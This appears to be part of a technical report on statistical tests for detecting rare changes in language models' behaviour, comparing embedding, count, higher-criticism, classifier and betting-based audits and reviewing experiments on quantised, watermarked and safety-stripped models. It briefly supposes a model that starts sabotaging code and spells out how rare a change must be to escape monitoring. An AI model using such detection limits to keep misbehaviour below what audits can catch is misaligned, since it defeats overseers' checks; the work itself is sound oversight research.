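With α = 5%, 80% power requires (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.25, so n must be at least ln 4/ε, or about 1.39/ε. For ε = 0.001, that is about 1,400 new outputs (own calculation).

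The true minimum is slightly higher, about 1.56/ε, because the 5% applies only to samples without a changed output. A developer could achieve it by recognising every changed output with certainty and, when a sample has none, reporting a difference at random 5% of the time. The simpler 1.39/ε is still a valid lower bound.

The bound does not depend on the dimension, the kernel or the number of old outputs, so a better embedding or a larger archive can't change it. For a practical monitor such as an 800-request fingerprint of the kind Leshin and colleagues use, it limits the power at ε = 0.001 to 60% (own calculation, assuming independent answers).

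### A worked example

Let each output be a vector of d = 1,024 uncorrelated numbers with variance 1, and let the centre of R lie at distance 32 from the centre of P. An ordinary answer also lies about 32 from the centre of P, since √1,024 = 32. Many embedding models give every vector the same length, so if P is centred on the origin, the centre of R can't be much further away than 32. It is that far away only if all the changed answers land on nearly the same point. More varied changes would partly cancel in the average, so the example favours the embedding test.

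With ε = 0.001 the mean moves by 0.032. The developer wants 80% power at a 5% false positive rate, and has these options:

- The developer compares the mean vectors without knowing the direction of the change. The √d formula gives 7 × 32/0.032², or about 220,000 outputs from each model.
- The developer knows the direction in which R lies and compares the averages along it. This takes 2 × 2.487²/0.032², or about 12,000.
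- The developer knows which behaviour to look for, has a judge that never errs, and the old model never shows the behaviour. As with the ten dangerous answers in the first section, shuffling puts all k flagged answers in the new sample with probability 1/2ᵏ. Four flagged answers give a p-value of 6.3%, which is too high, and five give 3.1%. For an 80% chance of at least five, the developer must expect 6.72 of them, which takes about 6,700 outputs.

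The next table adds the floor and repeats the calculation for a change that is ten times rarer (own calculations):

| Test | Outputs per model at ε = 0.001 | At ε = 0.0001 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between mean vectors | 220,000 | 22 million | hundredfold |
| Average along the known direction | 12,000 | 1.2 million | hundredfold |
| Count of a named behaviour | 6,700 | 67,000 | tenfold |
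| Floor for any test (new outputs) | 1,400 | 14,000 | tenfold |

With the 10,000 answers per model from the first section, the count has 97% power at ε = 0.001. The mean-distance test has 6.3% power, barely more than the 5% achieved by ignoring the data and reporting a difference at random 5% of the time (own calculation).

The number of answers needed for the two comparisons of averages grows a hundredfold because the shift to be detected is proportional to ε, while ordinary answers vary whether or not anything has changed. In the count, every ordinary answer scores zero and adds no noise. The developer only needs enough changed answers to rule out chance, and their expected number is nε. If the old model sometimes shows the behaviour, or if the judge errs, the count also has background noise and loses some of this advantage.

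This is consistent with the theory. Under the assumptions of *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, no test can beat 1/ε² once ε is small enough (own inference). The paper assumes that R produces no outputs where P has none, and that the ratio of their densities has finite variance under P. If R in the worked example is normal with unit variances, this variance is finite but exceeds 10⁴⁴⁴ (own calculation), so R and P can be treated as not overlapping for any ε that a developer could care about.

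The figure of 12,000 assumes that both models vary equally along the known direction. Yan and Zhang's variance formula keeps the two covariance matrices separate, which matters here because a thousandth of the new model's answers lie 32 standard deviations out, doubling its variance in that direction. With a threshold from shuffling, the requirement rises to about 18,000 (own calculation). Averaging wastes information even when the direction is known, and the developer could avoid this by counting the answers beyond 16 standard deviations instead. Almost no ordinary answer lies that far out, so this amounts to counting the rare answers, which needs 6,700.

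Switching the mean-distance test to a Gaussian kernel makes less difference. At the median bandwidth, the test needs roughly 130,000 outputs if the changed answers all share a single point in embedding space, and 280,000 if they are spread as widely as ordinary answers (own calculation).

The distance of 32 matters more. If the changed answers are negations that move the vector as in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, the mean-distance test needs about 3.7 million outputs at ε = 0.001. The count still needs 6,700 if the judge can recognise negations. Both figures are our own calculations and assume the vectors share no large common component.

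Old answers are often easy to collect, because the developer can gather them for as long as the old model is in use. With 19 times as many old answers as new ones, a single flagged answer in the new sample gives a p-value of 1/20, which is enough to report a difference at the 5% level. The developer then needs about 1,610 new answers, which is close to the floor, and about 30,600 old ones (own calculation).

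### Named and unnamed changes

The count does well here because the developer knew what to count. A judge that checks for dangerous instructions will flag nothing if the new model starts to sabotage code instead, however many answers the developer collects. The embedding test has the advantage that the developer doesn't have to choose which behaviours to check for. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code and detected the change from its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. I doubt anyone would have written a judge for that. But their fine-tuning seems to have shifted the model's answers in general, not just one in 1,000.

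The number of outputs needed grows slowly with the number of behaviours tested. Suppose the developer counts 1,000 named behaviours and divides the 5% false positive rate equally among them. Detecting a change in one behaviour then requires at least 15 flagged answers in the new sample if there are none in the old, and 80% power at ε = 0.001 takes about 18,000 outputs, less than three times the number for a single behaviour. For a million behaviours it takes about 29,000 (own calculation). These figures hold only if each behaviour has a perfect judge and the old model shows none of the behaviours, which gets less plausible as the list grows. The list also omits any behaviour that nobody thought to include.

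The developer can also run both tests on the same answers, each at the 2.5% level. The count then needs about 7,900 answers and the mean-distance test about 250,000 (own calculation). With 10,000 answers, the developer would be well protected against rare changes on the list. The mean-distance test would reach 80% power against unlisted changes only if they affected at least 0.5% of answers, even at the generous distance of 32.

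### A kernel concentrated on R

With the right kernel, the MMD test reduces to comparing how many answers the judge flags from each model. Let f(x) be 1 if the judge flags output x and 0 otherwise, and let k(x, y) = f(x)f(y). The squared MMD is then the squared difference between the two models' rates of flagged answers, which is ε². The change is still diluted, but ordinary answers no longer add noise, which closes most of the gap with the count. The test needs about 7,900 outputs rather than the count's 6,700 because squaring the difference discards its sign. If five flagged answers all come from the same model, the p-value is therefore 2/32, or 6.3%, so the test needs a sixth (own calculation).

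Gao and colleagues describe a kernel of this kind, in which an automated verifier checks whether each answer solves its task. They note that the MMD may then be zero even though the models differ, so, as with the count, the developer has to know R to write down f.

The Gaussian kernel probably does not avoid the problem. Its family of functions includes close approximations to functions that are high in one region and zero elsewhere, of the kind Ramaswamy and colleagues use in one of their proofs, but the MMD only allows functions of bounded norm. A function that changes sharply around a small region of a 1,024-dimensional space has a very large norm, and scaling it down to the allowed norm leaves little difference to detect (own inference).

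The kernel can also be learned from data. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2026) does this for tests that compare outcomes under two interventions, by training a neural network to maximise the estimated signal-to-noise ratio. It reports substantially higher power than with fixed kernels on images, text and graphs. To keep the false positive rate valid, the method trains, selects and tests the kernel on separate parts of the data. This split greatly reduces power when the change is rare. If the developer splits 10,000 answers from each model into three equal parts, each part contains about 3.3 changed answers. Even if training produced the perfect f from so few examples, the power on the final part would be 24%, compared with 97% for a count on all 10,000 (own calculation).

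Learning works better when there are more changed outputs to learn from. The method in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* moves a few local kernels towards regions where the new sample has too many or too few points. In samples of 1,000 lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy*, of which 50 (5%) were AI-generated, it had almost full power, at least five times that of the alternatives, which included an MMD test. At ε = 0.001, a sample of that size would contain one changed output on average, and the floor would limit any method to 68% power (own calculation). Adding kernels doesn't solve this, because each one can also fit chance fluctuations, which raises the threshold a real change has to exceed.

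The developer can also improve the test using only the old model's answers. Cheng and colleagues shape the kernel to the local covariance of the data, which can raise the test's power when the answers lie near a low-dimensional surface. *LOTTERY* (2026) computes features from the reference sample, such as an answer's distance from the centre of the old model's answers or from its nearest neighbours among them. The developer can then count unusual answers without choosing in advance which behaviour to look for.

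In the worked example, whether this helps depends on how the changed answers are spread. If they vary around their own centre as much as ordinary answers do, their squared distance from the centre of P averages 2,048. Ordinary answers average 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the two groups hardly overlap. Counting outliers then takes about 6,700 outputs, the same as for a named behaviour (own calculation, assuming normal outputs). But if all the changed answers land on one point at distance 32, they are as far from the centre, and from other ordinary answers, as an ordinary answer is. They differ from ordinary answers only in how close they lie to one another.

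## Theory: tests that look for a small changed subset

A developer who doesn't know which behaviour changed can score each answer by how unusual it is, for example by its squared distance from the centre of the old model's answers. In the worked example, this score separated the two groups almost perfectly because the centre of R lay at distance 32. If it were at distance 10, changed answers would score only about 2.2 standard deviations above ordinary ones on average (own calculation). Many ordinary answers would then score higher than most of the changed ones, so no single score would identify a changed answer. The developer would have to decide whether the 10,000 scores include ten that are slightly too high.

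### The detection boundary for a single score

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, study this problem in its simplest form. Ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, called the null. If the model has changed, a fraction ε of the n scores comes from the same distribution raised by μ. They express rarity and strength through two exponents:

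ε = n^(−β), μ = √(2r ln n)

A larger β means a rarer change, and a larger r means a stronger one. The highest of n ordinary scores is close to √(2 ln n), or 4.3 for n = 10,000, so when r < 1 a typical changed score is below the highest ordinary scores. When β is between 1/2 and 1, the number of changed outputs is between 1 and √n, which is too few to move the average noticeably.

If the developer knew ε and μ, the best test would be the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the scores are with and without the change. Yuri Ingster showed that its success depends on which side of a sharp boundary r lies:

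r*(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

r*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

Above the boundary, the false positive rate and the miss rate can both go to zero as n grows. Below it, they add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is no better than ignoring the data.

With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, β is ln 1,000/ln 10,000 = 3/4. The boundary is then r = 1/4, which means a rise of √(0.5 × 9.21), or about 2.1 standard deviations. Ten scores raised by that much move the mean of all 10,000 by 0.0021, and the standard error of the mean is 0.01. The change therefore reaches the boundary when the mean has moved by only about a fifth of its standard error. The same calculation for other sample sizes, still at ε = 0.001, gives (own calculation):

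| Outputs n | β | r at the boundary | Rise at the boundary | Shift of the mean, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.48 |

At a million outputs, where n = 1/ε², β reaches 1/2 and the boundary falls to zero. Because of the ε² dilution, averages also begin to show the change at this sample size.

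The boundary is exact only as the number of outputs goes to infinity, and 10,000 is far from that limit. By an inequality in Cai and Wu (2018), *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, no test can have more than about 43% power at a 5% false positive rate when ten scores are raised by 2.1. A test that counts scores above 4 has only 13% power, and reaches 80% when the rise is about 3.4 (own calculations, assuming that the developer knows the null exactly). Donoho and Jin warn that the required samples "can become enormous" near the boundary. In their example, β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, which is on the detectable side, but even with 10 billion observations the expected signal is 2.29, below the 2.50 that their theory uses as a threshold.

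Real scores won't follow this model exactly, but Cai and Wu extend the boundary to non-normal distributions and to changed outputs that differ in strength. If the rise varies among changed outputs, the largest rises determine the boundary, because the evidence is in the extreme scores. A wider spread in the changed scores also lowers the boundary. By a formula Cai and Wu quote, the boundary at n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001 drops from 2.1 to about 1.3 when the variance of the changed scores is 2, and to zero when it is 4 (own calculation). They also note that most tests based on averages, variances and other moments have no power when the changed fraction is this small.

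### Higher criticism

The likelihood ratio test needs ε and μ, which the developer doesn't know. Donoho and Jin's higher criticism statistic needs neither, and it succeeds everywhere above the boundary. They took the name and the idea from John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist whose 250 tests gave 11 significant results at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 that chance alone would produce on average.

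Tukey compared the number of significant results with the expected number at one level. Higher criticism makes this comparison at every level and keeps the largest excess. For the developer's scores it works as follows:

1. Turn each score into a p-value, the probability that an ordinary output scores at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call the i-th one p₍ᵢ₎. If nothing has changed, about a share p₍ᵢ₎ of the outputs should have p-values this small. The actual share is i/n.
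3. Divide the excess by its standard deviation under the null: HCᵢ = √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎)/√(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
4. Take the largest HCᵢ over the smaller half of the p-values, leaving out any p-value below 1/n.
5. Report a difference if this maximum exceeds a simulated threshold.

Of 10,000 ordinary scores, about 2.3 exceed 3.5. If eight scores exceed 3.5 instead, the statistic is at least (8 − 2.3)/√2.3, or about 3.7 (own calculation). *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) gives simulated 5% thresholds of 3.22 for 5,000 scores and 3.26 for 25,000. The statistic exceeds both, so the test would report a difference.

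The restriction in step 4 matters because, under the null, the smallest p-value is occasionally tiny by chance and gives a huge HCᵢ. Without it, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate rises to about 4.7, and the threshold for a 1% rate rises from about 4 to about 10.

Donoho and Jin show that when r < 1/4, the evidence is strongest near 2μ rather than near μ, where the changed scores are most common. In their simulation, a million scores include a thousand raised by μ = 2.04. About 500 changed scores lie above μ, but so do about 20,900 ordinary ones. Above 2μ there are about 21 changed scores and 23 ordinary ones. The excess is 4.3 standard deviations above 2μ, compared with 3.5 above μ (own calculation). In 100 repetitions, higher criticism gave clearly separated values with and without the changed scores.

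A developer could instead test only the highest score. This reaches the same boundary when β is at least 3/4 but does worse when β is smaller. Methods that pick out individual outputs while controlling the false discovery rate (the share of picked outputs that are wrong) also do worse when β is below 3/4. At ε = 0.001, β falls below 3/4 only once n exceeds 10,000 (own calculation), so for smaller samples the theory gives no reason to prefer higher criticism to the maximum. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, fails throughout this range because the many ordinary scores dominate the sum.

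### When the null comes from the old model's outputs

The developer doesn't know the distribution of ordinary scores and must estimate it from the old model's outputs. The estimate is least accurate in the upper tail, where evidence of a shift would appear.

*Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) replaces the known null distribution with the old sample. At each score t, the statistic is the difference between the shares of old and new outputs that score above t, divided by its estimated standard deviation. It uses only the ranks of the scores, so the scores can have any continuous distribution. For normal scores and a broader family that includes them, Huang proves that the test reaches the same detection boundary as one that uses the known null distribution.

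Using 10,000 old outputs in place of a known null reduces power at finite sample sizes. A count of scores above 4 then needs a rise of about 4.6 for 80% power, up from 3.4 (own calculation). A larger archive of old outputs narrows the gap.

Huang also shows that two standard rank tests lose all power as ε√n goes to zero. The Wilcoxon test counts how often a new score beats an old one, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions without rescaling it. At n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, ε√n is already down to 0.1. The tail-run test does better with very rare changes. It ranks all the scores together and counts how many from the new model come above the highest old score. With equal sample sizes, a run of at least five has a probability of about 1/32 if nothing has changed, which is enough to reject at the 5% level (own calculation). A perfect judge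 also needs five changed outputs, but in the tail-run test they must outscore every old output too.

The developer can also avoid having to know the null distribution by sending each prompt to both models and subtracting the old answer's score from the new one's. If the models are the same, these differences are symmetric around zero (own inference). Arias-Castro and Wang (2013), in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, test for this symmetry. They rank the differences by absolute size and, for every k, check whether too many of the k largest are positive. This test reaches the boundary and does not depend on the null's shape, whereas they find the t-test and the signed-rank test "grossly suboptimal" for sparse changes.

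A change can also affect only a few features of the outputs. Suppose the developer counts how often each of 10,000 words occurs in the two samples, and the change affects ten of those words. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) computes a p-value for each word from its two counts and combines the p-values with higher criticism. Because each word's base frequency is unknown, the r needed at the boundary doubles for common words. A word that occurs 400 times in the old sample would have to gain or lose about 61 occurrences, compared with 43 if the developer knew its true frequency (own calculation).

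Ten changed answers among 10,000 are unlikely to add 61 occurrences of a common word. Rare words are more promising. By the boundary that Donoho and Kipnis give for low counts, ten words that the old model almost never uses would each have to appear five or six times in the new sample for the change to be detectable (own calculation). Ten changed answers with a shared, distinctive vocabulary could achieve this if each word appeared in about half of them. If the base frequencies are known, any positive r is enough in the limit, so a large archive of old answers is especially valuable for rare words.

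### What is unsettled for vectors

Higher criticism needs one p-value per output, but each output here is a vector of perhaps 1,024 numbers, so it must first be reduced to a single score. One possible score is the vector's squared distance from the centre, but this ignores direction, and another score might separate the changed outputs better. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) derives a detection boundary for mixtures of vectors and other structured data under some technical conditions. Kotekal says it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to reach that boundary for vectors when the rarity of the change is unknown. Any reduction to one number may lose information, and higher criticism may not be optimal for any such reduction.

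One score that does work is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an output is under R than under P. Kotekal gives a sufficient condition for it to work. Higher criticism applied to these ratios adapts to an unknown ε, but the developer must generally know both P and R to compute them. A developer who knew R would probably write a judge instead. The remaining option is to learn the score from the data.

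### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier trained to tell new outputs from old ones supplies a learned score. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test in five steps:

1. Label every old output 0 and every new output 1.
2. Shuffle the outputs and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train the classifier on the training set.
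4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. If the models are the same, the accuracy over N held-out outputs is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4N).

The held-out set is necessary because a flexible classifier can fit accidental differences between the training samples. Those differences don't help it classify outputs it hasn't seen.

The test works well when most outputs differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used it to tell apart machine-learning papers from different fields, with 138 to 394 held-out papers per comparison, and their neural-network version detected the difference every time. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas and Wasserman (2016) show that when two normal distributions have different means and a known, shared covariance, a test based on the held-out accuracy of a standard linear classifier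 has power with the best possible rate.

For a rare shift, accuracy is a poor statistic. Suppose R doesn't overlap with P, and give the classifier perfect knowledge of both. It labels every changed output "new". An ordinary output is slightly more likely to come from the old model, so it labels all of those "old". It is then right about every old output and about a fraction ε of the new ones, which gives

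best accuracy = ½ × 1 + ½ × ε = 0.5 + ε/2

Any overlap between R and P lowers this further. At ε = 0.001 the best accuracy is 50.05%. The excess over chance is 0.0005 and the null's standard deviation is 1/(2√N), so 80% power requires

N = (2.487/ε)² ≈ 6.2 million

held-out outputs, half of them from each model, on top of the training set (own calculation, which agrees with the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab). The distance between mean vectors needed 220,000 outputs from each model in the worked example, so a test of accuracy does much worse even with a perfect classifier. With 10,000 held-out outputs its power is 6%.

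### Reading only the highest scores

The 6 million figure comes from the ordinary outputs. Under the usual null, the classifier's label for each of them is a coin flip, and the random variation across millions of labels hides a few changed outputs. But the perfect classifier labels every ordinary output "old", so its labels for them don't vary. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) describes a test that uses this by estimating the error rate separately for old and new outputs and computing the variance from the two rates. The paper shows that this test has at least as much power as one based on plain accuracy.

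The gain is very large for the perfect classifier. It makes no errors on the old outputs, and on n new ones the standard deviation of its average error rate shrinks to ½√(ε/n). The excess of ε/2 is then √(nε) standard deviations, where nε is the expected number of changed outputs (own calculation), so the test effectively counts changed outputs. The normal approximation is unreliable with such small counts. Three flagged outputs would lie 1.73 standard deviations above chance, enough to report a difference, but shuffling gives a p-value of 12.5%. With shuffling, the developer needs five flagged outputs, and therefore about 6,700 held-out outputs from each model, the same as with a perfect judge.

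A trained classifier won't behave like this by default. The labels on ordinary outputs in the training set are effectively arbitrary, so the classifier will probably give these outputs scores scattered around 0.5 and label about half of them "new". This brings the coin-flip noise back into both error rates. The developer can avoid it by counting only held-out outputs with very high scores instead of using the 0.5 cut-off, or by applying Huang's two-sample higher criticism or the tail-run test to the scores. Ordinary outputs in the middle of the ranking then add almost no noise. The developer can also read the top-scoring outputs to find out what changed, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend for classifier scores in general.

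*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) keeps all the outputs but uses the classifier's estimated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. The resulting statistic approximates the likelihood ratio test, so in the limit it loses no information, but this argument depends on accurate probabilities. At ε = 0.001, the correct probability that an ordinary output comes from the new model is 0.49975, compared with 0.5 if nothing had changed (own calculation). A classifier trained on a few thousand outputs can't be calibrated to that precision. Errors of a few percentage points on thousands of ordinary outputs could easily outweigh the effect of ten changed ones.

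### The cost of learning R

The results above assume a classifier that already recognises R. If the developer instead has to train one and splits 10,000 outputs from each model in half, the training set contains about five changed outputs and the held-out set about five more. Even if training produced a perfect classifier, the test's power would be only 56%, the chance that the held-out half contains at least five changed outputs, compared with 97% for the judge (own calculation).

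The classifier also can't learn much from five examples in 1,024 dimensions. The simplest linear classifier subtracts the average old vector from the average new one and scores each held-out output along the resulting direction. In the worked example, the true difference between the means has length 0.032. With 5,000 training outputs from each model, the measured difference has length 0.64 and is almost entirely noise. The learned direction therefore barely points towards R. Changed held-out outputs score on average only 1.6 standard deviations above ordinary ones, although they lie 32 standard deviations away along the right direction. For five changed outputs among 5,000, the detection boundary is at 2.3 standard deviations (own calculations), so the test would almost certainly find nothing.

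Training on more outputs improves the direction, and the held-out set then contains more changed outputs too. With 25,000 training outputs from each model the average rise reaches 3.6. At exactly that rise, counting scores above 4 in an equally large held-out set has roughly 80% power. But the learned direction depends on chance, and the rise varies from one training set to the next with a standard deviation of about 1.2. An unlucky direction leaves almost nothing to count, so the power averaged over training sets is only about 60%. Raising that average to roughly 80% takes about 35,000 outputs from each model for training and as many again for testing (own calculations, for normal outputs with unit variances). Three ways of testing the same change thus compare as follows:

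| Test at ε = 0.001 | Outputs per model |
|---|---|
| Distance between mean vectors | 220,000 |
| Linear classifier, counting only the highest held-out scores | about 70,000 |
| Count of a named behaviour, with a perfect judge | 6,700 |

The learned test needs a third as many outputs as the mean-distance test, even though it uses half of them for training. It needs fewer because it looks for a few large scores instead of a small shift in all of them. It still needs about ten times as many as the judge, because R is not given to it. Its advantage over the mean-distance test depends on the changed answers lying far out in a common direction. If the new model misbehaves in ten unrelated ways, each with its own direction, each is ten times rarer and much harder to learn.

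Using more of the data for training gives a better classifier but leaves fewer changed outputs to count in the held-out set. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that simple classifiers need less training data, which leaves more for the test, but they miss complicated differences. With only a handful of changed examples, I would start with a simple classifier.

Learned kernels face the same problem. The deep kernels of Leman and colleagues, for instance, need separate data for training, selection and testing. The mean embedding test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab included in their comparison, is a lighter alternative. It compares the two models' kernel mean embeddings at a few locations chosen to make the difference as large as possible. It had 95% to 100% power in five comparisons between fields. For a rare shift, one of the locations would have to fall in R, and only the few changed outputs in the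 training data can guide the choice of that location. If one does fall there and the kernel is narrow, the test comes close to counting changed outputs. If none does, the test measures chance differences between ordinary outputs (own inference).

### Nearest-neighbour tests

A test can also use the local structure of the sample without training anything. Norbert Henze's test pools the outputs of both models, finds each output's nearest neighbour, and counts how often the two come from the same model. This count tends to be higher when the models differ than when they are the same, because outputs of the same model then tend to lie together.

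*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes an asymmetric version for text that counts only old outputs whose nearest neighbours are also old. In simulations with 250 outputs from each distribution and up to 2,500 dimensions, it was weaker than the MMD against shifts in the mean. It did best of all the tests against a change in variance, where Henze's version lost almost all power. The asymmetric test also detected the difference between human-written abstracts and ones generated by GPT-4. However, its threshold formula gave an unreliable false positive rate on real text embeddings, so Zakharov et al. had to set the threshold by shuffling labels.

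None of these comparisons involved a rare change, which barely moves the neighbour count. With equal samples and no change, a quarter of all nearest-neighbour links run from one old output to another. Under the limits that Zakharov and colleagues derive, a rare shift that doesn't overlap with P raises this share by only ε/8. Detecting that at ε = 0.001 would take at least 25 million outputs in total (own calculation), because every ordinary output adds noise, as it does with accuracy.

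Nearest neighbours become useful when the developer reads only the closest ones. In the earlier example where counting outliers fails, the changed answers all land on nearly the same point at distance 32, while ordinary answers lie about 45 from one another. Five near-identical answers, all from the new model, have a p-value of about 3%, so 6,700 outputs from each model would be enough without naming the behaviour (own calculation). But real text has many clusters of near-identical answers, because models repeat refusals and stock phrases, and the developer would have to check how each cluster divides between the two models. With 1,000 clusters, this needs about 18,000 outputs from each model, as many as testing 1,000 named behaviours.

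## Controlled experiments: tests on language models that were deliberately altered

The sample sizes calculated so far assume particular distributions, mostly normal ones. Experiments on altered language models use real outputs instead. Researchers change a model in a known way and measure how often a test detects the change.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues designed their test for customers of model services, who can't see whether a provider has altered a model to save money. One common alteration is quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits. Another is a watermark, a slight bias in word choice that lets the provider recognise the model's text.

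In the main experiments, the researchers gave the model 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a 100-character Wikipedia extract in one of five languages. The answers were 50 tokens long. For each comparison, the researchers drew fresh samples 100 times, and they repeated everything with ten different sets of 25 prompts.

The kernel gives two answers a score of zero unless they respond to the same prompt. For answers to the same prompt, the researchers compared three kernels. Two are from the first section: the one-hot kernel, which checks for exact matches, and the Hamming kernel, which compares tokens position by position. The third, an all-substrings kernel, counts every run of tokens that two answers share and is slow to compute.

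The Hamming kernel did best, with a median power of 77.4% when given 250 answers from each model, or about ten per prompt. The one-hot kernel had only 4% to 5% power on a multilingual Wikipedia set, no better than chance, because almost no answer occurred twice. On coding problems, where models probably repeat themselves more, its power was 16% to 77%.

The median hides large differences between models. This table gives the Hamming test's power with 250 answers from each version:

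| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

When both samples came from the same model, the test reported a difference in 4% to 7% of runs, close to the intended 5%.

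250 answers can be enough to detect an alteration, even though the Hamming kernel represents each answer by one number for every possible token at every position, or 6.4 million numbers for Llama-3 (own calculation). A model uses only a few tokens frequently at a given position, so the effective dimension is far lower. The alterations also shift the token probabilities throughout every answer, so no unchanged answers dilute the difference.

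### What changes the power

The number of possible answers grows with answer length. Gao and colleagues varied the length from 1 to 50 tokens, using 250 answers from each model. The power of the classical tests, which compare how often each exact answer occurs, rose slightly up to about 5 tokens and then collapsed. Tests using the Hamming and all-substrings kernels lost much less power.

The test had less power when it compared characters instead of tokens, but an auditor may have no choice because many services return only text. For Llama-3 8B, power to detect 8-bit weights fell from 79% to 30%, and power to detect 4-bit weights fell from 93% to 38%. This is probably because one extra letter shifts every later character by one position, so the same words no longer line up (own inference). With 1,250 answers from each model, power rose to 96% and 100%, respectively.

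When the researchers raised the number of answers from the original model to 10,000 but kept only 250 from the altered model, the Hamming test gained only a little power. This fits the earlier calculation for large archives of old answers.

The choice of prompts mattered more. On one model, the test detected 8-bit weights in 11% of runs when all the extracts were in English and in 100% when they were all in French. A power figure for quantisation measured on one set of prompts is therefore a poor guide to the test's power on another. Adding prompts raised power as long as the number of answers grew in proportion.

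The Hamming test needed the fewest samples for most alterations, but it was weak against 16-bit weights, the mildest alteration. Its power rose only slowly as samples were added, while the other tests reached full power with enough samples. The Hamming kernel's mean embedding records only how often each token occurs at each position, so the test misses changes in which tokens occur together.

### Fine-tuning, replaced models and commercial services

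The same test can detect very light fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a small learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test had more than 50% power. This was true both for computer code and for Wikipedia extracts similar to the test prompts, though power rose sooner for the Wikipedia extracts.

Replacing one model with another is easier to detect. When the test compared characters in 250 answers per model, it had 100% power for nearly every pair among 13 models. The exceptions were pairs within the Llama family, where power was as low as 53%. The test had at least 97% power to detect a change in temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5.

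The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. Nine providers offered these endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. Because 16-bit weights are common, the researchers accepted an endpoint if it matched either the full-precision or the 16-bit version. They also lowered the false positive rate to 1%, repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the repetitions found a difference. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

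The audit flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Some endpoints' outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights as much as a different model's would. The result doesn't show intent, because a mistake in the decoding settings can also change the distribution.

The audit also does not show that the other 20 endpoints were unaltered. Under its rules, the test had 0% power to detect 8-bit weights for Llama-3 8B, 12% for Llama-3.1 8B, and between 6% and 50% power to detect watermarks. Liang co-founded Together AI, an audited provider whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

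### Testing one behaviour by betting

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) call the task of detecting such shifts "behavioural shift auditing". They reduce each output to a single score between 0 and 1. In their main experiments the score is toxicity, which they measure with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.

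They use a method known as testing by betting, in which an imaginary gambler bets that the two models differ. The gambler's wealth measures the evidence:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Send the next prompt to both models and score the answers. Call the old model's score b and the new model's b′.
3. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. Multiply the wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).
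4. Report a difference if the wealth has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false positive rate.
5. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the scores so far and return to step 2.

Suppose φ has learned to score mild answers +0.2 and toxic ones −0.2. If the old answer is mild and the new one toxic, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.4. In the opposite case it shrinks by a factor of 0.6, and if both answers are mild it stays the same. If answers change from mild to toxic on 10% of prompts and from toxic to mild on 2%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 130 prompts (own calculation).

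If the two models have the same score distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever φ is. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This lets the developer check after every prompt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch would make a false positive more likely.

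To measure the test's power, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models, Llama3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten corrupted checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that differed more from the original.

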